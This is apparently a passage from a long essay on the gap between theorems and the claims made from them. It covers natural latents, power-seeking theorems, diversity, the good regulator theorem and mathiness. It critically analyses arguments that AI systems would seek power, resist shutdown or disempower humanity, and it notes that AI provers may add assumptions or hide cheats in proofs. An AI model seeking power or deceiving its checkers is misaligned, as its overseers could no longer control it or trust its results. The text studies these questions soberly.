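The proof depended on a result that Wentworth and Lorell had posted the day before, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). They start with a latent whose two redundancy errors are at most *ε* and replace it with a new one drawn at random using only *Y*. In the bathroom example, you look at the mirror and draw a temperature at random from the distribution of temperatures given the mirror's state. Once you know the mirror's state, what your skin feels gives you no more information about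 the new temperature, so one redundancy error is now zero. Their claimed theorem was that the other error is at most 9*ε*.

They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

which is the cost of using a distribution *Q* to model data that really come from *P*. The three errors are KL divergences between the true distribution and one that satisfies the condition exactly. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The argument had three steps:

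1. Hide the latent behind a constant most of the time, showing its real value only with a small probability *p*. All the errors shrink by the factor *p*. If the bound failed anywhere, it would therefore also fail for errors as small as we like, so it is enough to prove it for tiny errors.
2. For tiny errors, replace the KL divergence with twice the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_i(\sqrt{P_i}-\sqrt{Q_i})^2$. Unlike KL divergence, Hellinger distance behaves like ordinary distance in space.
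3. Go from the old latent given *Y* to the new latent given *X* in three moves, each of length at most √(*ε*/2). The whole distance is at most 3√(*ε*/2), and twice its square is 9*ε*.

In the second post, Wentworth and Lorell started from the resampled latent, and they called the resampling step "load bearing". They reduced the latent's errors until none could fall further without another rising. They then argued that merging all the values of such a latent that predict the same thing about *Y* produces a deterministic latent.

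They also had numerical evidence from a computer search for the worst case, which found a new error about four times the sum of the two old ones. This suggested a limit of about 8*ε*. Several commenters congratulated them. Jeremy Gillen wrote that the first step "feels like magic" and that he was "kinda suspicious of it", though everything else made sense to him. Wentworth agreed that the technique felt powerful and said they hadn't explored much how to generalise it.

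At that point a reader had good reason to think the conjecture was true, but nobody outside the pair had reported checking every step. Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward". In September they published *Natural Latents*, and the post announcing it said the proof let them write the paper about deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality". They later added an update saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

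### The flaw

Gillen and Alfred Harwood had meant to try for the bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell closed it just before they started, so Gillen and Harwood decided to study the proof and improve its bound instead. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) say they found the flaw after about 20 hours and then spent several days making sure of it.

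The second step is wrong. KL divergence is close to twice the squared Hellinger distance when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and the first step doesn't change that ratio. Suppose one distribution gives an event probability 0.5 and another gives it 0.01. The KL divergence is 1.61 and twice the squared Hellinger distance is 0.90. If we replace the outcome with a constant all but one time in a million, both numbers become a million times smaller, and the first is still 1.8 times the second. With more extreme probabilities the gap is much wider, because KL divergence has no upper limit and twice the squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 4.

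The proof had a bad step, and the claim was also false. Here is a simple made-up example. Let *X* be a fair coin toss. *Y* normally shows the same result but, with a small probability *η*, shows a question mark instead. Let the latent be *X*. Someone who knows only *Y* lacks one bit about *X* whenever there is a question mark, so one redundancy error is *η* bits and the other is zero.

Now resample the latent from *Y*. The new latent equals the toss if *Y* shows it, and is a fresh coin toss if *Y* shows a question mark. If the new latent differs from *X*, then *Y* must have been a question mark, so even someone who knows *X* can learn about the new latent from *Y*. The resulting error is *h*(*η*/2) − *η*, where *h*(*q*) is the entropy of an event with probability *q*. That is 3.5 times the original error when *η* is 1%, 10.2 times when *η* is one in a million, and eventually more than any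 given multiple. (The "theorem" assumed that nothing has probability zero, but giving the impossible combinations minute probabilities hardly changes these figures.)

This also suggests why the search was misleading. Wentworth and Lorell took their ratio of about four from a point on the plot where the original errors totalled 0.005 nats. In the question-mark example, the ratio at the same total error is 3.8, and it rises so slowly as the errors shrink that a plot of ordinary size wouldn't show it passing nine.

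People had seen the counterexamples before they believed them. Wentworth and Lorell's own searches had turned up similar cases, which they put down to rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Gillen thought the same about his and spent a full day looking for the bug. He and Harwood then recalculated with a program that could use as many digits as they needed, and the first counterexample they posted had a ratio above 10. With Lorell's help they found others in which the ratio grew without limit. (The program had a bug of its own that sometimes caused them trouble, so they switched to another.)

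Wentworth first replied that the flaw wasn't obviously fatal. After checking the code, he and Lorell thought there was a more than 80% chance that it was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory". The conjecture was open again, but nobody had refuted it. In the question-mark example, *X* is already a deterministic latent with a total error of only *η*, so no resampling is needed.

### Changing the measure of error

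Lorell repaired the resampling step at the end of October by measuring error differently. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, compares each of two distributions with their average:

$$JS(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}\!\left(P\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}\!\left(Q\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right).$$

The square root of this quantity is a true distance, so an argument by successive moves works without any approximation. Lorell proved that after resampling, no error is more than five times the sum of the original three. In the question-mark example, the error grows by a factor of about 1.8 however rare the question marks are. He also tested the bound numerically. A reader had an AI model write another search for counterexamples and reported that it found none, but said he hadn't read the code.

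Lorell had proved a different claim, and wasn't sure whether to use the new measure everywhere. One commenter argued that KL divergence was the principled choice because the theory is about concepts that different minds would arrive at. Minds should prefer models that compress and predict well, and KL divergence measures how far a model falls short in both. In Carnap's terms, the new measure was more fruitful but perhaps less similar to the idea the theory was meant to capture. A reader in November could accept Lorell's theorem, but it didn't settle the original conjecture.

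### A search for the worst case

Gillen and Harwood kept looking for a proof or a counterexample. By January 2026 they had found neither, but they had computed the best stochastic and deterministic latents for many distributions. The worst ratio of total errors they found was about 1.82, in the family of fair coin tosses that includes the example above. They almost proved that this is the limit for that family, but they had not ruled out that another latent might do better than the stochastic one they had identified.

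Harwood and Gillen also searched variables with three possible values each, where the worst ratios clustered around 1.79. But this larger class includes the two-valued cases, since the third value can have probability zero, so its true maximum can't be below 1.82 and the search must have missed the worst cases. They warned that their optimiser often got stuck and that the problem grew quickly with the number of values.

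One of their attempted proofs relied on a constant and a copy always being available as latents. The conjecture would follow if no stochastic latent could do much better than the better of those two. A commenter showed that this approach can't work in general. Let *X* and *Y* be strings of 2*k* random bits that share their first *k* bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with no error, but the constant and the copy each have an error of *k* bits.

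Gillen and Harwood called their results moderately strong evidence for the conjecture. That seems fair, although the earlier search had also seemed to support a bound that turned out not to exist. They thought an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

### The Lean proof

It took seven months. In August 2026 Lorell announced a proof in Lean, the proof assistant described in the previous section, after about a month of trying different ways to use AI language models. He proved that there is a constant *C* such that for any *X* and *Y* with finitely many values, some function *f* of the two satisfies

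$$I(X;Y\mid f)+H(f\mid X)+H(f\mid Y)\;\le\; C\,\big[\,I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;Y\mid X)+I(\Lambda;X\mid Y)\,\big]$$

for every latent Λ. Lorell's value of *C* was 1771.

Lorell established that a limit exists, but the bounty required much more. If each stochastic error is at most *ε*, their sum is at most 3*ε*, so the theorem guarantees only that each deterministic error is at most 5313*ε*. For variables with two values, the theorem adds almost nothing. Either the constant or the copy always has a total error of at most half a bit, and the theorem improves on that only if the stochastic total is below about 0.0003 bits.

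Commenters soon posted improvements. One reported that Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, had lowered the constant to 698, and a later comment gave 96. Another commenter used GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to extend the result to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on how many there are. Lorell's numerical searches had suggested that the true constant was about 1.838, but a commenter then reported that it was at least 1.948. The searches had correctly suggested that a limit existed, but they had not found the worst case.

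Lorell didn't publish the proof in prose, joking that it was "not suitable for even impolite human company", and he hadn't gone over its details carefully himself. He wanted a constant between about 2 and 5, partly because a proof whose constant is close to the true value should reveal more about why the theorem holds.

### Checking that the statement was the right one

Readers' main worry was whether the AI models had proved what Lorell intended. One commenter had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a problem easier. Another had spent about two weeks getting Fable to work on the same conjecture. Fable claimed a similar result, then found and fixed flaws in it dozens of times. He gave up because he couldn't tell how much of the result was real.

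Some readers compared the Lean statement and its definitions with the informal conjecture and thought they matched. This takes far less work than reading the proof, and if the statement is right, the kernel's check of the proof is enough. Another reader had AI models look for tricks, and they reported none. But someone replied that an AI model reading another's work might adopt the same way of thinking, including a tendency to hide a cheat.

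The best check came from a reader who had written his own formal version of the conjecture before Lorell's announcement, without using AI. He connected Lorell's proof to his version with a little extra code, and Lean accepted the result. He then ran it through Comparator, a program for checking proofs that might be deliberately deceptive. According to its page in Lean's package directory, Comparator guarantees that a proof has the same statement as a separate file the user supplies, that it uses only the axioms the user allows, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. This assumes, among other things, that the kernel is correct and that the submitted code can't escape the isolated environment it runs in. He therefore didn't have to trust anything an AI had written. He and Lorell could still have misread the conjecture in the same way, but that is unlikely for a statement this short.

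The follow-up results show that such checks were worth doing. The researcher who extended the result to many observations first said that he had looked at the formal statements and was happy with them. He later noticed that his proof covered only "weak" natural latents, which can be recovered from all but one of the observations. He had meant to cover "strong" ones, which can be recovered from any single observation, and he went on to prove bounds for both. Similarly, when the constant first dropped to 698, the main theorem in the files still had 1771, and 698 appeared in a different statement.

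By the end of August 2026, there was very little reason to doubt that some constant exists. The smaller constants and the lower bound depended on comments and code that fewer people had examined.

### A tempting stronger version

Lorell's theorem adds the three errors, so a deterministic latent may have a larger mediation error than the stochastic one it replaces, as long as the total is small enough. One commenter wanted a cleaner result, in which the mediation error doesn't increase and the redundancy errors grow by at most a constant factor.

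Another commenter posted a counterexample written by Claude Opus 5, also an Anthropic model. It uses the two coin tosses that agree with probability 0.9, and a latent that reveals *X* at random one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. The latent's mediation error is 0.99 × 0.531 = 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.01 × 0.469 = 0.0047 bits. A constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, just above the limit. Every other function of the two tosses has redundancy errors totalling at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times the latent's total. This ratio grows without bound as the probability of revealing *X* approaches zero.

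A random latent can switch between being a constant and being a copy, so its errors fall between theirs, while a function has to be one or the other. If we allow even a slightly larger mediation error, the constant qualifies and the counterexample fails. The counterexample doesn't affect Lorell's theorem, because the copy's total error is 0.469 bits, lower than the random latent's 0.530. The commenter who had proposed the stronger version agreed that it was false and began working on a weaker one.

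### What the theorem leaves open about minds and networks

The theorem doesn't show that natural latents are common, and its guarantee is worthless if no stochastic latent has a small error. One researcher argues informally that natural latents should be common wherever a learner compresses repetitive data, because a learner that generalises well has to notice repeated information and store it somehow. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't depend on it or support it. Mixing in a little of a different distribution can also stop a latent from being natural, as the title of another forum post, *natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures*, suggests. We can rarely be sure that real data contain no such mixture.

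The theorem also does not show that a brain or a neural network represents the latents that exist. The translation results in *Natural Latents* concern Bayesian agents that already agree about what they will observe, and people and AI systems may not agree about this. Lorell's proof gives no practical way to find a good deterministic latent even where one exists, and he has said that he would like a proof that does. The commenter who extended the theorem to many observations doubted that it was particularly important for the wider research programme on natural abstractions. A year earlier, Wentworth and Lorell had expected that programme to build on the theorem.

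They did describe a way to look for natural latents in data by searching for three variables such that each mediates between the other two. Any one of the three is then a stochastic natural latent over the others. If the errors are small enough that the constant doesn't matter, the theorem guarantees that the other two variables share some information that either one determines almost exactly. Someone would still have to find such variables inside a trained network and identify what they share.

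## From a proved theorem to a claim about the world

Many theorems, like Lorell's about natural latents, do not by themselves establish the claims that made people interested in them. This is easy to miss because authors often state the theorem and the claim in the same words.

One way to find the gap between the formal conclusion and the advertised claim is to write them side by side, spell out every technical term, and list what must be added to the first to get the second. To get from the jury theorem to the claim that crowds are wise, we need only evidence that real voters meet the theorem's two assumptions, but other theorems need a longer list.

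### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that capable AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, because these are useful for almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to prove a version of it.

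They study a simplified world with finitely many states, in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1. When *γ* is very close to 1, a policy's total reward depends almost entirely on where the agent ends up.

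The paper defines the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here *R* is a reward function and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step.

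Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose among three final states has a power of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three such rewards.

Now put an agent at a fork and let it care only about its final state. On the left is one final state, in which the agent is switched off. On the right are three others. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going right is then optimal with probability 3/4. (This matches the power of 3/4 only by coincidence. The probability is the same for any continuous distribution, while the power depends on which one we use.)

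Early versions of the paper assumed independent draws of this kind. The published version instead counts the ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards to different states. An action "tends to be optimal" compared with another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the other. For example, if the left state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, moving the 1 around the final states gives four reward functions, three of which favour going right.

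The proof works by swapping rewards. For any reward function that makes going left optimal, exchanging the left state's reward with that of one state on the right makes going right optimal. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many reassignments favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues prove that the same argument works whenever the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other, provided the agent can't reach either set by some other route.

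But suppose designers want the agent to switch itself off, and they succeed in making the left state the best one nine times in ten. Going right is then optimal with probability 1/10. This is consistent with the theorem, which also covers probability distributions over reward functions. If the remaining tenth is split evenly among the three states on the right, reassigning the probabilities among the states gives four distributions, including the designers' own. In the other three, a state on the right has the 9/10 probability, so going right is optimal with probability 29/30. The theorem is satisfied because three of the four distributions favour going right, even though the designers' distribution does not.

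The claim in the paper's title also depends on more than the definition of power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which going north gives the agent more power than going north-east (3/4 compared with 2/3), yet going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. Going north leaves more destinations within reach but is a detour for most goals. Their theorems therefore show that seeking power tends to be optimal under certain conditions, not in every environment.

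### From optimal policies to AI systems

The formal conclusion is that, in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, keeping more options open is optimal for at least half of the reassignments of any reward function. People have used it to support the claim that advanced AI systems will probably seek power over humanity. The formal conclusion and this claim differ in at least five ways.

| In the theorem | In the claim about AI | What one would have to add |
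|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies | Trained systems | Evidence that trained systems resemble optimal policies in the relevant way |
| Most reassignments of rewards | Most goals that AI systems will have | An account of which goals designers and training produce |
| A finite, fully observed set of states | The real world | A reason to divide the world into those states |
| Power as average achievable reward | Power over people | A reason why more of the first requires more of the second |
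| A tendency to choose one action | Behaviour extreme enough to disempower humanity | A reason to expect that degree |

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal, that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. But they also conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

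Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disputed the use of optimal policies in an online exchange with Turner. The best possible policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and require infinite computation, so he doubted it could teach us much about systems people can build. He also thought a randomly initialised network trained on a random reward would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal.

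Turner compared his approach to studying how a spherical cow rolls downhill before adding the complications of a real one. To connect optimal policies to imperfect ones, he suggested that for most goals even humans can think of a better plan than being switched off, so a smarter system should too. This is reasonable for a system that already has a goal and makes plans to achieve it, but Ngo's doubt was partly about whether training would produce such a system. Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening to him was "a serious error".

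Turner also came to think that the paper mistakenly treats reward as what a trained system aims at. In training, reward determines how the network's parameters change. A network rewarded for winning games may have learned to pursue winning, to pursue something that usually accompanied winning, or nothing that should be called a goal. He still considers the paper well written within its scope. But he was reluctant to publicise its sequel, because he thought it would reinforce worries about "utility maximization" that he had come to see as subtly misguided.

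The sequel, which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli in 2022, drops the requirements that policies be optimal and that the agent observe everything. It requires only that the decision procedure be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a parameter such as the reward function can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. This covers agents that settle for a good enough option, agents that compare a few random plans, and even agents that minimise expected utility. In the fork example, the lowest of the four rewards is also on the right with probability 3/4, as is a final state picked at random. This makes the result much more general, but also suggests that it depends mainly on how many final states lie on each side and less on how intelligently the agent pursues its goals.

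### Which goals, and which states

Counting reassignments is informative about real systems only if the reassigned goals are ones the systems could easily have had. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that they are. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to turn out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of reassignments that favour crime, without making him much more likely to be a criminal.

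A defender can reply that we have less control over what a neural network learns than over what a child learns, and that harmful goals may be hard to distinguish from good ones during training. This might be true, but it is a claim about training and needs evidence about training. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the theorems "designer-neutral" for this reason. They describe what would happen if designers used no judgement at all, but we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will make.

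Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved a follow-up result in 2023 that partly addresses this problem. They consider only goals that fit the rewards a system received in training, and then ask what the system would do in a new situation. Training doesn't fully determine a system's goals, so counting the goals that remain is more reasonable than counting every possible goal. But this still assumes that the remaining goals are about equally likely, and a network's architecture and training method may make some far more likely than others.

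The count also depends on how one describes the world. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reassignments favour entering it. In the fork example, dividing the left state into ten makes going left optimal with probability 10/13 instead of 1/4, although the agent is just as harmless there as before.

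Thorstad thinks this leaves two replies. One is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them safe. The other is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. The second reply seems right, but then the number of states on each side isn't a good guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

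Sometimes a more detailed description removes the tendency altogether. Imagine a chatbot whose state is the full text of a conversation that never ends. Every message leads to equally many possible continuations, so no message keeps more options open than another. The toy coherence theorem also depends on how much each state records. Turner agreed that optimal policies have no particular tendencies in the chatbot model, and replied that one has to argue for the theorem's relevance to each environment separately. He suspected that realistic goals would be simpler than arbitrary preferences over whole histories, and that most simple goals would favour seeking power. This is plausible, but neither version of the theorem proves it.

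### From keeping options open to taking power

An agent that tends to keep its options open might not want power over people. In the paper's sense, an agent gains power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, whether it wants to save whales, drink green tea or rule the world. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why such agents tend to disempower others.

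The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what we can predict about an agent if we assume very little about its desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow found biases towards keeping options open, keeping current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. But Gallow also argued that disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad adds that a tendency can be real but weak. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He therefore separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third. He also points out that avoiding shutdown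 comes later in the argument. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI system that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that the system would try.

Other philosophers are more sympathetic to the original idea. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends what it sees as a kernel of truth in instrumental convergence and defines three versions of the thesis, which differ in strength. It concedes that often none of an agent's options gives it more power than the others in a sense that matters for most goals, in which case the thesis makes no prediction. But it argues that the thesis is more likely to be predictive if future systems get opportunities for absolute or near-absolute power. An agent's options would then be easier to rank, but someone would still need to show that such opportunities will arise.

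None of this shows that AI systems are safe. A good argument that they would seek power could start from how people train them and how they behave, and might not need a theorem. The theorems explain why very different goals can favour the same action, but predicting what real systems will do depends mostly on the right-hand column of the table.

### Diversity and ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem in 2004 that many people know by the slogan "diversity trumps ability". Their paper has a more cautious title, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

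There is a finite set of possible solutions to a problem, each with a value, and one of them is best. A problem-solver starts somewhere, looks for improvements and stops when they can't find any. In a group, one member picks up where another stopped. The theorem assumes four things:

- nobody ever moves to a worse solution;
- nobody finds the best solution from every starting point;
- for any solution except the best, someone in the pool can move on from it;
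- one type of problem-solver has the highest average score.

In a made-up example, solutions A, B and C are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Ann can get from A to C but gets stuck at B. Bob can get from B to C but gets stuck at A. If all three starting points are equally likely, Ann scores (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83 on average and Bob scores (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Together they always reach C and score 1.

In a large crowd where each person is equally likely to be a copy of Ann or of Bob, the ten best will all be copies of Ann, so as a group they get stuck at B as she does and score 0.83. Ten people chosen at random will include both types with probability 99.8%, and will then score 1. The general proof has the same two parts. In a large enough crowd, the best individuals are all copies of one another, while a large enough random group includes every type and so never gets stuck.

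The published assumptions need a small repair. They let group members move between solutions of equal value, so one member could keep moving the group from X to Y while another kept moving it back, and the group would never reach the best solution. The proof works if we also assume that no two solutions have the same value.

| The theorem | The slogan |
|---|---|
| A large enough random group does better than equally many copies of the best individual | Diverse teams do better than teams of experts |
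| Everyone agrees on which solutions are better | People may disagree about what they want |
| The pool can jointly get past every obstacle | Some problems may defeat everyone available |
| Members build on one another's work without cost | Larger and more varied teams may struggle to communicate |

Page popularised the result in his book *The Difference*, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore used it to argue that decisions by the many can be wiser than decisions by the few. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked it in *Does Diversity Trump Ability? An Example of the Misuse of Mathematics in the Social Sciences*. She argued that the theorem was trivial once stripped of its notation and that it did not support claims about real people. Hong and Page had also run computer simulations in which random groups did better than groups of top performers. Thompson attributed this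 to randomness, which often helps algorithms search, rather than to diversity.

Triviality is a weaker objection than it sounds, because an easy proof can still draw attention to something people overlook, in this case that a group of the best individuals may all have the same blind spots. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the simulations in 2019, arguing that the random groups succeed because of their diversity rather than because their members were chosen at random.

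But the simulation results also depend on the kind of problem. In the original simulations, the value of a solution is unrelated to the values of its neighbours. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied this in 2019 and found that the advantage of diverse groups depended on how random the problem was. They advised against reading such results too broadly, and the same caution seems fair for the theorem. It describes one way a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individuals, and anyone who wants to apply it to a company or a parliament has to find out whether the best individuals there get stuck in the same places.

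### The good regulator theorem

Sometimes most of the gap comes from a single word. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper on control theory, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. People have cited it as proof that a brain or an AI system must contain a model of the world to control it.

In the theorem, the outcome depends on a system's state and the regulator's action. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. Suppose that on cold days a heating controller sometimes turns the heating on and sometimes leaves it off, with different results. It could make the temperature in the house more predictable by always choosing the action that leads to the more common result. If both actions had the same result, switching between them would be needlessly complicated. So the simplest good regulator always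 responds to a given state in the same way.

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a "model" of the system only because its action is a function of the system's state. By that definition, a roof that keeps a room dry in all weathers is a model of the weather, since responding the same way to every kind of weather is also a function. Calling this a model is close to what McDermott meant by a wishful mnemonic. The word "good" also means less than it suggests, because a heating system that keeps the house at exactly 5 °C all year would be perfect by the theorem's standard.

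A repaired version requires stronger assumptions. In 2021 John Wentworth considered a regulator that observes a system, stores information from those observations in a limited memory, and only later receives one of many possible goals. If the goals are varied enough, the memory has to preserve the probabilities of the system's possible states given the observations. Such a memory is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model, but one would still have to show that a given brain or AI system faces this kind of task.

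### Mathiness

In 2015, the economist Paul Romer named some gaps of this kind "mathiness". *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* contrasts good mathematical theory, which ties its words tightly to its symbols, with work that looks similar but leaves the connection loose. One of Romer's examples was a model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott in which output depends on a quantity called "location". He complained that nobody could say how to measure how much location a country had. He compared this with Robert Solow's earlier work on growth, in which "capital" clearly referred to things like machines and buildings.

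Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt applied the term to machine learning in their 2018 paper *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They meant mathematics that impresses or confuses readers when it should clarify. They particularly criticised theorems that lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claim. Their examples included the convergence theorem for Adam, which assumed convex losses, while those of neural networks aren't convex. This objection would hold even if the proof were correct. They also criticised a theoretical discussion in one of Steinhardt's own papers.

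The charge of mathiness is easy to abuse. Romer said that mathiness let academic politics pass for science, but he was a party to the dispute about growth theory, and one can't infer an author's motives from an equation. Every model also leaves things out, so a hostile reader can always find some slippage. Lipton and Steinhardt included their own work in their criticism, which suggests that it is fairer to criticise particular passages and leave motives aside. A critic should be able to point to the sentence where a word changes meaning and say which conclusion depends on the change. By this standard, Turner and colleagues' theorems aren't mathiness, and they clearly label their conjecture about resources as a conjecture. The fault lies with later readers who cited the theorems as proof of the conjecture.

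Neither Romer nor Lipton and Steinhardt measured how common the practice was, and recent evidence also consists mostly of examples. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about AI systems and human override, calls instrumental convergence the "central empirical-theoretical result" on which it builds, and quotes Bostrom's informal statement of it. That label is stronger than the evidence for the thesis. However, the paper also discusses Gallow's criticism and concedes that the direction of an incentive isn't enough to make a prediction without its size, which is the kind of qualification that Romer found missing.

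AI models have made it easier to give a bad claim a mathematical form. People have already used one to write a formalism supporting Time Cube, a crank theory that each day is really four simultaneous days. They reported that the mathematics was valid. If so, a proof assistant would not reject it, and a reader would have to ask how its symbols relate to actual days.

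## What a model supports when nothing is proved about its target

Most gaps between theorems and slogans arise because people read a result about a simplified structure as a result about the world. Some philosophers think their colleagues would make this mistake less often if they described their work differently. They think much formal philosophy builds models, as biologists and economists do, rather than proving philosophical theses, and that readers should judge it by the standards that suit models.

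### Formal philosophy as model-building

Williamson (2018), in *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method*, notes that scientists rarely find informative laws without exceptions about complicated things. "All tigers are striped" is false, because some tigers are albino. Scientists instead study a simpler system that shares a few features with the real one, rather than weaken the law until it is true but useless. For example, one well-known pair of equations describes how the numbers of foxes and rabbits rise and fall. The equations ignore the plants that rabbits eat and allow fractional populations, such as 199.5 rabbits, but they correctly predict some general patterns in real populations. Most philosophy is about human beings, who are also complicated, so Williamson thinks philosophers should expect much of their progress to come from building better models.

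His example is a lottery with 100,000 tickets and one winner. Suppose you accept any statement that is at least 95% probable. You will accept that the winning number is at least 5,001, and you will accept that it is at most 95,000. But you won't accept that both are true, because that is only 90% probable. With enough tickets, the same thing happens for any threshold above 0% and below 100%. In a real lottery the organisers might miscount the tickets or lie about them, but adding this to the model would only distract from the problem.

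Philosophers usually give up a general claim once someone finds a counterexample. By that standard most models fail at once, because their simplifying assumptions are false. Williamson replies that a model should be replaced only by a better one, which should reproduce the old model's successes as well as deal with the counterexamples. He also worries that relying on counterexamples makes philosophy fragile, because philosophers who misjudge a single case may reject a true theory and never return to it. A mistaken judgement does less damage when philosophers compare models on many points. He makes an exception for fields such as logic, where people have found informative universal laws.

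Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, applies this view to formal work on what people ought to believe. He concentrates on Bayesianism, which represents strength of belief with probabilities, and argues that we must either treat it as a model or reject it. A Bayesian agent has an exact probability for every statement and is certain of every logical truth. If this is a literal theory of rationality, mathematicians were irrational not to be certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. If rationality doesn't require such certainty, the theory contains a falsehood, and we need some way to decide which of its other consequences to believe.

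A modeller can treat perfect logical knowledge as an idealisation, a deliberate distortion that makes a problem easier to study. The model then needs a key, like a map's, that specifies which of its features users should carry over to the target. The key to a Bayesian model might limit the model to uncertainty about facts that people learn from experience and exclude uncertainty about mathematics.

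Completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two things, needs a more careful key. On one reading, the model represents a way of filling the gaps in a person's beliefs, and rationality requires only that the gaps can be filled coherently. Users can then rely on the model where it ranks two events the person has already compared. They shouldn't rely much on the exact probabilities, because different ways of filling the gaps may give different numbers. Nor can they cite the model as evidence that real agents have no gaps.

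Authors could abuse this flexibility by dismissing any embarrassing consequence as a side effect of idealisation once a critic has found it. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe refuses to use this defence for her theory of vagueness, and wants readers to take its every implication literally so that a counterexample can refute it. Roussos instead asks modellers to state the purpose, scope and key of a model at the outset. Critics can then test the stated restrictions, and the author can't escape each objection by adding a new one.

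### Whether a normative model has any data

We can check a model of the fish in a pond by counting the fish. But if people's reasoning doesn't match a model of rational belief, the people may be irrational. One could therefore object that a normative model, one used to work out how things ought to be, has no data to test it against.

Roussos answers that the data are mostly considered judgements, such as the judgement that it is irrational to believe a contradiction. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum had written that normative models fit normative facts. Roussos prefers to speak of judgements because scientists also fit their models to measurements rather than directly to the facts, and measurements can be wrong. Thinking a judgement over is then a bit like cleaning data, and a philosopher may sometimes reject a judgement as an outlier.

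Lukas Beck and Marcel Jahn gave a simpler answer in 2021. They hold that a normative model succeeds if it fits independently justified judgements, and that we can then extend the pattern to new cases. Even a machine learning system that nobody understands could be a good normative model by this standard. Roussos objects that they give no reason to expect the pattern to continue and no way to tell where it stops. Scientists usually extend a model to new cases because they think it captures a stable mechanism. A system that merely fits judgements also wouldn't explain why its recommendations are right.

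Treating judgements as data works best where nearly everyone agrees. Most people find it odd to accept each of two statements but refuse to accept both together, so the lottery is a real problem for the 95% rule. Judgements are less useful as data for Newcomb's problem, because careful people disagree about it, their judgements may depend on the decision theory they already favour, and we have no independent way to check who is right. A modeller also can't count a judgement as support for her model if she built that judgement into it.

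### What a model can show

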